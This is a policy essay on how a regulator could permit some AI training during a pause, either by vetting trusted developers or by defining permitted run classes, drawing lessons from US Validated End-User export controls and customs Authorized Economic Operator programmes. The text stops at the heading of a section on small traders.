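# Authorizing AI training during a pause: trusted developers or permitted types of training run

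## What a training pause would still allow, and two ways to decide it

A pause on AI training is a halt, by treaty or law, to training above some limit, with stated exceptions. Developers constantly train new models, from large chatbots to programs that sort photographs, and few people who want a pause want to stop all training, so someone has to decide which training may go ahead. A regulator could examine each request individually, or it could give permission in advance, either to developers it has vetted or to kinds of training it considers safe. Governments already give advance permission in other fields. US export controls let Validated End-Users receive listed goods without a licence for each shipment, and customs services do lighter checks on vetted traders, known as Authorized Economic Operators.

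No pause is in force as of December 2026. Researchers have drafted agreements for one, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have unveiled a bill. President Trump has dismissed safety warnings and House Speaker Mike Johnson has rejected an emergency moratorium, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have each voluntarily delayed training, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

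### Training runs and their size

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for a given input. During training, a computer feeds the model data, measures how far its output is from the desired output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A training run is one continuous process of this kind, including any later restarts. A developer that stops in March and resumes from the saved parameters in May has made one run. If restarts counted as new runs, a developer could stay under any per-run limit by splitting a large run into small ones.

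The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with decimal points. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 989 trillion of them a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need around a week for a run of 10²² FLOP. Those figures come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organization that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. At the same speed, the sixteen chips would need about twenty years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that mark, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft estimates that about 30 models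 had done so by 2025. Frontier developers get there in weeks or months by using thousands of chips at once. A government can hope to find and count such large collections of expensive chips.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do. They instead use the number of operations (FLOP) as a proxy for danger, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

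The FLOP count can mislead most when a run starts from an existing model. In pre-training, the initial stage, a developer trains a blank model on a huge general dataset, which gives it broad abilities. Post-training is further training of an existing model, for example by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. A post-training run builds on the abilities the model already has, so a small number of FLOP can produce a very capable system. Under the MIRI draft, any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training and is limited to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the limit for a new model. The limit is lower because governments can't recall copies of models that people have already downloaded, but may be able to stop people from making large modifications to them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models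 had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had made many of them available for anyone to download.

### Where the line falls

Nearly all proposals for a pause would restrict only AI development above some threshold. The 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would block training runs that exceed a critical amount of computation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal body has rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs",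 according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A pause on training also leaves people free to use the models they have. Running a finished model, called inference, doesn't change its parameters. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, would permit inference on the grounds that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. That was a safer assumption in August, when the paper appeared, than it is now. VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. If they are right, it is too late for a halt to training to be enough. Scher and colleagues concede the general point that once somebody has trained a model that could do catastrophic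 harm merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well.

One reason to leave some training legal during a pause is that a ban on all of it would cover a good deal of ordinary software. The definition of AI in the MIRI draft is so broad that its drafters worry about catching spellcheckers and image recognition, which they consider obviously safe. A total ban would also be hard to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the search for hidden chips is the first part to fail as the limit on training falls. Satellites reliably detect a facility of roughly 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones, and to enforce a rule against week-long runs on sixteen chips, inspectors would have to look for something that fits in a university laboratory. Koopmanschap and Barten add that governments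 will more readily accept an agreement if permitted work can continue under it.

### The trouble with reviewing every run

The cautious way to regulate training that stays legal is to license each run individually, after a regulator has reviewed it. The MIRI draft does this for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Before starting, the developer must disclose all its training code and data, along with an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and the article that sets out the procedure gives them no deadline.

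Two inspectorates could easily spend longer reading the data than the chips spend training on it. A data centre with 1,000 H100s working at full speed would finish 10²² FLOP in about three hours and 10²⁴ in under two weeks. Real runs get perhaps half that speed, so they take twice as long. Developers also train repeatedly, changing the settings when they dislike the result. The draft counts large-scale searches for better settings as training too, and the only changes it provides for during a run are small ones that its technical body, the international agency that would administer the agreement, has approved beforehand. Nobody knows how long such reviews would take in practice, since no such inspectorate exists.

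Some of this delay is acceptable, since a pause is meant to slow things down. For runs close to the ceiling, where an error could be serious, a slow and skeptical review is probably appropriate. It makes less sense for small runs that look just like many earlier ones. The alternative for those is standing authorization, which permits many runs in advance without a separate decision on each.

### Who is training, or what

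A regulator can give standing authorization to a developer or to a type of training run. To grant a developer trusted status, the regulator vets the organization and then lets it train. To authorize a run class, the regulator describes a type of run by size, data or purpose, and anyone whose run fits the description may proceed.

Suppose three hospitals want to train a model to find early lung tumours on CT scans. They will train it from scratch on scans alone, using 3 × 10²² FLOP, which would take 64 H100s about eleven days at half their peak speed. Under the MIRI draft's ordinary procedure, they would need an individual licence.

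Under trusted status, the regulator would check who controls the hospitals' consortium, how well it guards its computers, and whether its past declarations were accurate. That might take months, but it would happen only once. If the hospitals passed, they could start training on lung scans immediately and on heart scans a month later. They could also train models unrelated to medicine, unless the regulator wrote limits into the authorization. If they failed, or never applied because the vetting would cost more than the model, they would have to wait for an individual licence or ask an approved developer to train the model for them. A large AI company with trusted status could train the same model on the same scans without waiting.

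Under a run class, nobody needs to investigate the hospitals. The regulator has published a definition, say "under 10²³ FLOP, using only medical images, for diagnosis", and the run fits it. So would the same run at a start-up nobody has heard of. The large company gets the same treatment for this run and no help from its reputation with any other. (The MIRI draft has room for something similar, since its technical body may presume approval for medical technology.)

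The hard questions now concern the definition. The hospitals might add the radiologists' written reports so that the model can draft its findings in words, and the data would then no longer be only images. Or they might save money by starting from a general-purpose model that already handles pictures and text. Their run would then be post-training, and it would produce a general model with a medical speciality. A regulator that had approved the hospitals as an organization might never hear of either change, but one administering the run class would have to rule on both. It would depend on the hospitals to declare the changes or on inspectors to notice them.

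The AI proposals provide little precedent for using the developer-based approach on its own. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include approval by an authority before training, and two of those four also include licences for developers or users. In those two, the licence seems to be an additional requirement rather than an exemption from review.

### Coverage rules and permission rules

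Much of the existing argument over whether to regulate AI by developer or by model is about coverage rules, which decide which developers owe duties such as reporting. Authorizing training during a pause requires a permission rule, which decides which developers or runs may go ahead. Because a coverage rule burdens the developers it names and a permission rule gives them a privilege, an argument that works for one may fail for the other, or even support the opposite conclusion.

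David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to Amodei's plan for risk assessments and outside audits. VandeHei and Allen quote him as calling these "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use. If he is right, the obvious remedy is to exempt small developers by applying the duties only above a certain company size. But a rule that permitted training only above that same size would take the right to train away from the small developers the exemption was meant to protect.

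Much the same applies to the case for watching large developers closely. They build the most powerful models, which is a good reason to make them report more than anyone else, but if anything it counts against letting them train without asking permission.

Under a coverage rule, a firm that wants to avoid reporting duties has a motive to look small, perhaps by splitting itself into subsidiaries, so the regulator has to find it. A firm that wants permission to train will come forward with its records, but has a motive to make them look better than they are. Mistakes are also more serious under a permission rule during a pause. If the regulator overlooks a developer under a coverage rule, it can demand the missing report the next year. If it wrongly gives a developer permission, that developer may train a model that the pause was meant to prevent, and once someone has copied the parameters,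 it may be impossible to get them back.

Arguments about measurement apply to both kinds of rule, because a regulator that can't count FLOP reliably will misapply a FLOP limit in either. A single threshold can also serve both purposes. In the MIRI draft, a developer above 10²² FLOP must report the run and wait for consent. Raising that threshold to 10²³ would spare the three hospitals the paperwork, but it would also let anyone else train a new model of that size, for any purpose, without asking for consent.

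## Validated End-User status in US export control

Since June 2007 the United States has given some foreign buyers of sensitive goods trusted status, so each shipment to them does not need its own licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, created this Validated End-User (VEU) programme for companies in China in *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), published in the Federal Register. Companies in India can now apply too.

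Most of the goods have both civilian and military uses. A machine that etches chips for telephones can also etch them for radar. Nobody can tell from examining the machine which it will be used for, so BIS has to judge the buyer.

### Licences for sales, status for buyers

Ordinarily, an American company that wants to sell chipmaking equipment to a factory in China must apply for a licence. The licence lets it send specified goods to a specified customer, generally for two years. Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application. They often attach conditions, for example that the factory may not use the machine to make chips with features below a certain size. After delivery, a US official may visit to confirm that the machine is there and being used as the licence allows.

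That system already had too few inspections when the programme began. From fiscal year 2002 to 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials bound for China, and 903 of them required Commerce to check the goods after delivery. These figures come from *Export Controls* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Commerce barred the auditors from publishing how many checks it had made, but GAO described them as limited, even after a 2004 agreement with China allowed more.

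VEU status belongs to the customer, so any American exporter can rely on it when shipping to that customer. The status has no end date.

### How a company gets in

BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires an applicant to tell BIS about its owners, subsidiaries, joint ventures and connections to any government or armed force. The applicant must list every item it wants, with the item's classification number and intended use, and the address of each site that will use it. It must also describe its record-keeping and provide a letter, signed by someone with the power to bind the company, that accepts the restrictions and agrees to visits by US officials. An exporter can apply on a customer's behalf, and the US government can nominate a company, which can decline.

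Commerce begins with an internal review. Its staff check the company's ownership and compliance history, compare the application with enforcement records, consider whether the requested items make sense for the company's business, and have the intelligence agencies vet the parties to the application.

The decision then passes to the End-User Review Committee, whose members come from Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and other agencies where appropriate. BIS's *§ 748.15 Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the main regulation, lists what the committee considers, including the company's record of using controlled goods only for appropriate purposes, its past compliance with US export controls, its ability to meet the programme's requirements, its plans for its technology and its relationships with other firms. The committee also considers how well the company's own country controls exports.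 It can ask for a visit before approval.

The committee must agree unanimously to admit a company or to add an item to what the company may receive, but a majority can remove either one. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, an agency that disagrees with a decision can take it to a more senior interagency committee. The committee that admits companies also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organizations subject to extra export restrictions. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add an organization to that list, but only a unanimous vote can remove one. Under both sets of rules, tightening controls takes fewer votes than loosening them.

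The committee has 30 days to decide once its members have a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. A rejected company is no worse off than before, since exporters can still sell to it under ordinary licences.

### Particular buildings and particular goods

BIS approves a company only for particular sites and goods. According to its *Validated End-User Program FAQs*, an approved factory may not pass its imports to another factory of the same company unless that one is also approved. The list of approved companies, which BIS reprinted in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), includes street addresses and building numbers. The entry for Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, uses asterisks to show which of its Chinese sites may receive which goods. Its Shanghai headquarters could receive technical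 information about certain equipment but not the equipment itself. Boeing Tianjin Composites, which makes aircraft parts, could import machine tools only if their accuracy was no better than 13 microns.

A company in China may use what it receives only for civilian purposes, and the programme excludes goods that the United States controls for reasons of missile technology or crime control. The company must also report any material change in what it told BIS, even years after it was admitted. The status is therefore much narrower than trust in a company's general judgement. It resembles an authorization that names the data centre of the three hospitals in the earlier example and allows only medical models.

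### Reviewing the company instead of the shipment

Once a company is approved, officials no longer check each order before it leaves the United States. In 2008 Commerce described to GAO the reviews meant to make up for this. Every six months, staff would review each company using public data, the company's own reports and intelligence. Six months after the first shipment, they would start a further series of reviews that also used export records from the Census Bureau and American suppliers. Depending on the results, the committee could then order an on-site review.

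An on-site review can cover much more than a check on one machine. For example, officials might compare a chip factory's orders with its customer list to confirm that it sells to civilians. But although the company must agree to host reviews, the government is not required to carry any out.

### What the auditors found in 2008

The committee admitted its first five companies in October 2007. Together they had accounted for 18% of the value of licensed US trade with China in 2006, and Commerce expected another five to bring the share to 40%. Commerce hoped that officials who no longer had to process licences for well-known buyers could spend more time on lesser-known ones. One of its directors told GAO that this might not happen, because licence applications were rising every year and the time saved might only keep scrutiny at its existing level.

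In practice, the status saved little time. During the programme's first nine months, only about 6% of American exports of chipmaking equipment to China used it, and the rest were shipped under licences. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 18%, which covered licensed goods of every kind. Of the three approved companies that could receive chipmaking equipment or materials, only one had received any by June 2008. Exporters had also obtained three licences for goods they could have shipped without one.

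One company blamed a slump in its industry and another was still upgrading its administrative systems. A third said that some suppliers preferred their existing licences because the US Commerce Department had added paperwork to the new route. The department had added it because inspections were hard to arrange. In the month the first companies were admitted, China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies from hosting foreign export-control investigators without its permission. The ministry wanted visits to follow either the 2004 agreement or a new one. To use the 2004 agreement, the US side had to ask approved companies to obtain a statement from the Chinese government, which the programme's rules had never required. This reduced the convenience that was the programme's main attraction.

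The agencies had also not settled how to inspect companies. In April 2008 Commerce circulated draft criteria for choosing which companies to visit, but the other agencies had still not agreed to them that September. Commerce's export control officer in Beijing told the auditors that she knew of no procedures for conducting a visit. The committee hadn't visited any of the five companies before approving them, because its members already knew them from their many past licences. That was a sensible reason to skip a visit, but it meant that the new status depended on a record built up under the old system, and a company without such a record would have had much less evidence to offer.

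GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the programme until it had both an agreement with China and procedures for on-site reviews. Commerce disputed the premise, saying that it could already inspect under the 2004 agreement, that it had general procedures for checking how buyers used American goods, and that it needed to tailor each on-site review to the company. It also objected to the word "trusted" because companies earned their status by passing a rigorous screening, and it suggested "pre-screened" or "authorized" instead. GAO answered that Commerce officials had used "trusted" themselves, most recently in testimony to Congress that April. Commerce had a point that companies were screened, but without visits the screening depended heavily on how well officials read the files.

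The United States and China reached an agreement on inspections in January 2009, and Commerce told GAO that it had begun on-site reviews. GAO then closed both of its recommendations as implemented. The agreement is classified, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the reviews were.

### The dispute over two of the first five

Nine months before the audit came out, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks exports useful for making weapons, had criticised the screening itself. It argued in *In China We Trust?* (2008) that two of the first five companies didn't meet the programme's own criteria.

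Shanghai Hua Hong NEC was a chip manufacturer. Its majority owner, through a chain of holdings, was China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that also made military electronics. In 2006 the State Department had punished one of the conglomerate's other subsidiaries under a law against weapons proliferation to Iran and Syria. The Justice Department had called another subsidiary a "technology procurement arm" of the Chinese army. BHA Aerocomposite Parts belonged partly to AVIC I, the state manufacturer of China's fighters and bombers. Its other owners were the American companies Boeing and Hexcel, which had both paid fines over alleged unlicensed exports to China.

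The Wisconsin Project also explained that an approved company could cheat by ordering more than it needed and passing the surplus to a military affiliate. Under ordinary licensing, an official sees the quantity before the goods leave, but reports under the programme might arrive long after the goods were in use. The Wisconsin Project added that a company caught cheating might face no penalty beyond losing its status. This is slightly overstated, since BIS treats misuse of the status as a violation of the export regulations, which carries its own penalties. But American prosecutors would have trouble prosecuting a state-owned company in China.

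The case against the two companies rested on the conduct of their owners and sister companies, which is weaker evidence than misconduct of their own. One of its most concrete examples also counts against ordinary licensing. In the early 1990s, Commerce licensed sales of chipmaking equipment and powerful computers to a subsidiary of China Electronics Corporation, which later exported an air surveillance radar to Iran. If the American equipment helped make the radar, individual review had failed to prevent it. Still, a screening ought to catch ownership ties, and the committee either missed these or decided they didn't matter. In its reply to GAO, Commerce insisted that none of the five was a "Chinese company" and counted two as joint ventures with partial Chinese ownership.

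BHA seems to have stayed on the list as Boeing Tianjin Composites. The 2024 entry for that company dates back to the October 2007 notice that admitted the first five companies, and BHA is the only one of the five that fits the description.

### Approved data centres

For most of its history, the programme mainly covered factories. In October 2024, two years after the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips, BIS extended it to data centres. An approved operator could receive the chips and other controlled equipment for named data centres without individual licences. BIS expected ten applications. It excluded countries under a US arms embargo, including China, so the extension was for operators in places such as the Middle East, where American officials wanted AI chips to go but worried about who would use them.

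The 2024 Federal Register rule set additional requirements for data centres because they sell computing time, often to remote customers, whereas chip factories make products that an inspector can count. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with organizations under US sanctions or export restrictions. They also had to describe their guards, cybersecurity, staff checks and system for logging activity, and estimate how much computing power each intended use would require. The applicant's government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure.

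BIS could then attach conditions to the approval, such as keeping out anyone who worked for an organization on the Entity List or limiting the computing power that the operator could sell to customers from countries of concern. Every six months, the operator had to report its stock of controlled equipment, how it was using its computing power, who its customers were, and what each was doing. Much of that report would be useful to a regulator that wanted to know about large training runs.

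### Universal and national status

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS changed the three-month-old data-centre programme by issuing the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of controls on AI chips and on the parameters of the most advanced models. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, published at the time by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the two kinds of data-centre status the rule created. A company from the United States or certain allied and partner countries could become a universal VEU, which allowed it to build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries under a single authorization. Companies from other countries that were not under an arms embargo could become national VEUs, with permission to build in specified locations.

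BIS required more of national applicants than of universal applicants, even though universal applicants could put chips in more places. Under the amended Supplement No. 8, only national applicants had to submit a customer list, which the 2024 rule had required from every data-centre applicant. Only they had to show that they could tell whether the chips had left the approved country, for example by timing the signals between the chips and secure servers nearby. BIS evidently considered a universal applicant's home country a good enough substitute for some of the evidence about customers.

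There was no time to find out whether either category worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the rule, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it. A year later the rule was still law. GAO's legal opinion *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that Commerce was operating as though it had repealed the rule without having done so. BIS had sent a draft repeal to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that by the middle of the year BIS planned to complete the repeal by the end of September. In June, the published regulations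 still included both categories and their application requirements.

### The removals of 2025

The programme's instability most affected some of its largest users. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to advanced factories in China, it at first exempted foreign-owned factories. In 2023 Commerce widened SK hynix's Validated End-User (VEU) status (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, are among the world's largest makers of memory chips.

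On 2 September 2025, BIS published *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*. It removed the Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix, and Intel's subsidiary in Dalian, from the Validated End-User list, effective 31 December. SK hynix had agreed in 2020 to buy the Dalian factory from Intel for $9 billion and had since taken control of it, so two of the three entries concerned SK hynix.

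BIS gave no reason in the rule beyond the committee's decision, and it alleged no violation. It did not have to ask for comments first, because US law exempts export-control rules from the usual consultation. It estimated that the removals would lead to 1,000 more licence applications and 495 more hours of paperwork a year, or about half an hour to fill in and submit each application. The estimate leaves out the time officials would spend on reviews and factories would spend waiting for parts.

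Commerce gave its reasons outside the rule, calling the exemptions a "Biden-era loophole", according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). It replaced them with annual licences that let suppliers send the factories certain equipment and technology, up to fixed quantities, but nothing for expansion or technology upgrades. This is a compromise between standing authorization and case-by-case review, because a factory can plan its maintenance for the year but has to negotiate again for the next.

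### What the companies can count on for 2027

SK hynix needs a licence renewed each year to keep its Dalian factory running, and in early November 2026 it was still discussing the 2027 licence with Commerce. They also disagreed about a separate request for equipment to fill an empty part of the building. SK hynix describes this as installing machines in a room it already has, while US officials see a possible expansion, which their policy forbids. AsiaOne reported that executives of the SK hynix subsidiary Solidigm had by then met Commerce officials nearly ten times since late August. Commerce had neither approved the request nor formally refused it.

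Solidigm planned to invest about $45 billion in two factories in New York State and argued that greater production in Dalian would help pay for them. *SK Hynix's China plans pose test for US semiconductor investment goals* (Lee, 2026) described a growing conflict between US efforts to limit chip production in China and to attract South Korean investment. A member of a congressional commission on China told reporters that nothing would proceed "without a green light from the White House". *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung and SK hynix were both increasing their spending on equipment for their Chinese memory factories through 2027, even as access to Western tools became harder to predict.

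The companies obtained the status by showing that they would use American goods properly. Now that they have lost it, to renew their licences they must persuade officials that another year of production in China suits American policy, and having something to offer in return evidently helps.

### Trust that depends on policy

GAO described VEU status as valid in perpetuity unless revoked, but BIS reserves the right in its FAQs to amend or revoke a company's status at any time, as circumstances warrant. The committee may have had secret grounds for removing Samsung and SK hynix. But Commerce publicly gave policy reasons and kept licensing exports to the same factories, which would be odd if it thought them unreliable. BHA apparently kept its status for at least seventeen years despite public objections to its owners. Good behaviour seems to have been necessary to keep the status but was not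 sufficient.

A regulator can also make a status less valuable without removing anyone from the approved list. Since January 2025, the United States has presumed that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless a company on an approved list confirms otherwise. Twenty-four packaging companies, which assemble finished chips, could do so by confirming that a chip had fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion. In November 2026, BIS withdrew this option for chips whose designers were based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or in countries of concern such as China. According to the South Korean report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from using Southeast Asian shell companies to order chips just under the limit. Six of the approved packagers, including Samsung, are South Korean. They kept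 their approval but can no longer use it for chips from these countries, because of what other companies might do.

A regulator in charge of a training pause might welcome this much freedom to withdraw permission, because if it had to prove a violation first, it could be too late. But a company that expects to lose its status at the next change of government has less reason to spend money on compliance or open its records. Commerce has kept some leverage after each removal, because a chip factory constantly needs spare parts and new tools, which the United States can refuse to supply. A developer that lost its trusted status, though, would still have the models it had already trained.

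## Authorized Economic Operator status in customs

Customs services give trusted status to far more companies than BIS does. BIS started its Validated End-User programme with five companies, while EU customs services started theirs in 2008 with 512 traders and had 18,210 by 2022. In 2020 these Authorized Economic Operators (AEOs) took part in 74% of imports into the EU and 83% of exports from it. These figures come from the European Court of Auditors' 2023 special report *Ovlašteni gospodarski subjekti* ("Authorised Economic Operators").

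Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) status exists because customs officers can't inspect all the goods that cross a border. Goods worth about €241,000 cross the EU's external border every second. In June 2005 the World Customs Organization (WCO) adopted the SAFE Framework, a set of common standards meant to deter terrorism, protect customs revenue and make trade easier. The WCO added the AEO programme in 2007, and countries now run their own versions based on the standards. The 2025 edition requires AEOs to adopt a code of ethics and puts more emphasis on employees who help smugglers.

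### What a trader must show

The EU programme is open to any business involved in moving goods across the border, including manufacturers, carriers, warehouse keepers and customs agents. It offers two kinds of status, one for simpler customs procedures and one for security, and a business can hold both.

For either kind of status, a trader must have a clean record of following customs and tax rules, keep accounts and transport records that customs can check, and have enough money to meet its commitments. For simplified procedures, it also needs experience or qualifications in customs work. For the security status, it must control who enters its premises, screen its staff and know its business partners. Under the new EU customs code, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), it must also instruct its employees to tell customs about suspicious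 movements of goods.

In return, customs inspects the trader's goods less often, usually warns the trader before an inspection, and handles its shipments first. Customs may still inspect any shipment. According to the *2016 OAS Guidelines* (Agencia Tributaria, 2016), the Spanish tax agency's edition of the EU guidance, officers can do so because of a specific threat or because another law, such as one on product safety, requires a check.

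While BIS wants to know what a buyer will do with a machine, customs authorities are more concerned with whether a trader controls its own business well enough to notice when something goes wrong.

### One company's application

The World Customs Organization's *Customs AEO Validator Guide* (2018), written for the officials who assess applicants, describes the usual steps in applying for AEO status. The company fills in a self-assessment questionnaire and sends it with its application. Customs checks that the information is complete and either accepts the application for assessment or explains why not.

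Officials then collect what they can about the company and work out where the risks are. They must examine every part of the business involved in international trade, so the company can't leave out a badly run warehouse. During the site visit, they read the company's procedures and test them. For example, they might follow a shipment of brake discs from the order through the warehouse to the accounts.

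This work requires people who understand bookkeeping, computer security and the trade itself, so customs may need a team or outside specialists. The guide requires these officials to be independent and to declare any connection with the applicant, but it also has them advise the company throughout the process and then recommend whether to approve it. An official who has spent months helping a company improve its procedures may find it hard to recommend a refusal.

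The officials' report identifies the remaining risks and any changes the company must make. The company carries out an action plan and provides evidence that it has done so. If customs is satisfied, it grants the status.

In Britain the status has no expiry date, according to *Authorised Economic Operator Criteria*, guidance from the UK's tax and customs authority, HMRC. HMRC reviews the company periodically but expects it to do most of the monitoring itself. The company must report within 14 days any change that might affect its status, such as a second warehouse or new accounting software, and it may have to pay a penalty if it doesn't. HMRC reassesses the company if there is reason to think the company no longer meets the criteria.

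If the company discovers that it has been declaring saddles under the wrong tariff code and tells HMRC, it will normally keep its status, as long as it has found the cause and taken steps to prevent a repeat. This gives it a reason to look for its own mistakes. Companies would be better off not looking if HMRC punished every error they reported.

### Suspension and procedures under way

After contacting the company, HMRC can suspend its status if the company breaks the conditions and does nothing about it for 30 days, or if there is good reason to suspect a customs crime. A suspension can last up to 60 days for the British simplified-procedures status and 30 days for the security status. If the company still hasn't solved the problem, HMRC revokes the status and the company can't reapply for three years. The company can ask for an independent review or appeal to a tribunal. A company that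 gives up its status voluntarily can reapply at any time, so one that expects to lose it may have a reason to withdraw first.

The EU's procedure is similar. Under guidance from Agencia Tributaria, a trader has 30 days to respond to the findings or correct the problem before customs suspends its status. The suspension lasts 30 days, and customs can extend it by another 30. Customs can suspend the status immediately when public safety, health or the environment is at risk, but under the guidance it should use this power sparingly.

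A month's notice is reasonable for an importer with poor records. But during a training pause, a month could be long enough for a developer with 1,000 H100s to finish the run that worried the regulator, even if that run were as large as the MIRI draft allows.

In Britain, HMRC lets a suspended company finish customs procedures that were under way when the suspension began, but not start new ones. Under the EU guidance, a suspension likewise doesn't affect unfinished procedures. This makes sense for goods, since a container in transit has to go somewhere and customs can still inspect it when it arrives.

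If the same rule applied to AI training, a developer could finish a model even after losing the regulator's trust. If later restarts counted as part of a run, the developer could also argue that a run it had stopped months earlier was still under way. There is less need for such leniency in training, because a developer can resume a halted run from its saved parameters. A halt would still be expensive if the chips stood idle, and an approved developer would want to know in advance who would pay for this.

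### Accepting another country's vetting

A trader approved in one EU country has the status in all of them. Customs services outside the EU run their own programmes, and under mutual recognition each side gives the other's approved traders some of the benefits it gives its own. By the end of 2022 the EU had concluded agreements with Switzerland, Norway, Japan, Andorra, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada and Moldova. These agreements commit the EU to rely on vetting by both American and Chinese customs, but only for traders with the security status.

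For this to work, each side must accept that the other's criteria and obligations are equivalent to its own. EU law also generally requires reciprocity, so a country that wants benefits for its traders has to offer them to the EU's. The two sides must also exchange data so that customs officers can check whether a foreign company named on a shipment is on the approved list. Andorra concluded its agreement in 2012, but it was still not in force at the end of 2022 because the two sides had exchanged no data. Canada's agreement was waiting for an automatic system to exchange the data.

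Customs officers don't always apply an agreement once it is in force. The European Court of Auditors found that EU countries rarely recognized foreign AEOs. Ireland didn't automatically recognize even AEOs from other EU countries, which had to point out their status to get some of the benefits, according to The Irish Times' *Trusted traders scheme need more clarity, European auditors warn* (2023).

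Recognition also makes each country depend on how strictly the others enforce the rules. A trader can lose its status for a serious infringement or repeated ones, and the five countries the auditors visited (Bulgaria, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain) all interpreted those terms differently. Ireland had no clear definition and decided case by case. A trader might therefore keep its status in one country after conduct for which another would have revoked it, and every other EU country would still be supposed to honour that status. When customs in one country asked another whether an applicant met the criteria, the second country didn't have to reply.

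If the United States and China each approved their own developers under a pause and accepted the other's list, they would have the same difficulty. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as a serious violation, and each would need a way to challenge an approval it thought was wrong.

### How well the programme works

The figures are most favourable on speed. In one national programme described in WCO News, customs released approved traders' exports in 65% less time than other traders', and their imports in 81% less. Over four years the average workload fell by more than 30%, and the customs service moved about 100 clearance officials to other work. Commerce had hoped the VEU programme would bring similar savings. Some of the difference in speed probably comes from selection, since companies with good records and orderly paperwork would clear customs faster than average even without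 the status.

Traders seem satisfied too. The European Commission's reply to the auditors, *The Authorised Economic Operators* (2023), cited a forthcoming study in which a large majority of EU holders considered the benefits greater than the costs. That majority would not include companies that never applied because of the cost.

It is harder to tell whether the programme makes trade safer. The auditors concluded that it does, and that it protects the EU's revenue. They found the legal framework generally sound and the procedures for approving traders adequate. But they also found no reliable common method for measuring the programme's performance and no numerical targets. Countries didn't have to send the Commission performance data, and the number that did so varied between 9 and 26, according to Agence Europe's *Court of Auditors says that common transit system is not correctly applied*.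 The auditors seem to have based their favourable conclusion on safety more on the programme's design than on measured results.

Lighter checks make it harder to measure how well approved traders comply. If customs inspects them less often, it will find fewer violations among them even if they break the rules as often as everyone else. To compare the two groups fairly, it would have to inspect random samples of shipments from both. A regulator that stopped reviewing trusted developers' runs would have the same problem, and might take finding no violations as evidence that it had chosen the right developers.

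Even the number of traders who lose their status is uncertain. EU law requires countries to record every reassessment, suspension and revocation in a shared database, but the auditors found that some records were missing or inconsistent. The Commission acknowledged the problem and said it had been checking the data's quality since 2021. Earlier audits had also pointed to a risk that importers were understating the value of cheap parcels linked to AEO status and misusing the duty exemption for them.

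### Small traders

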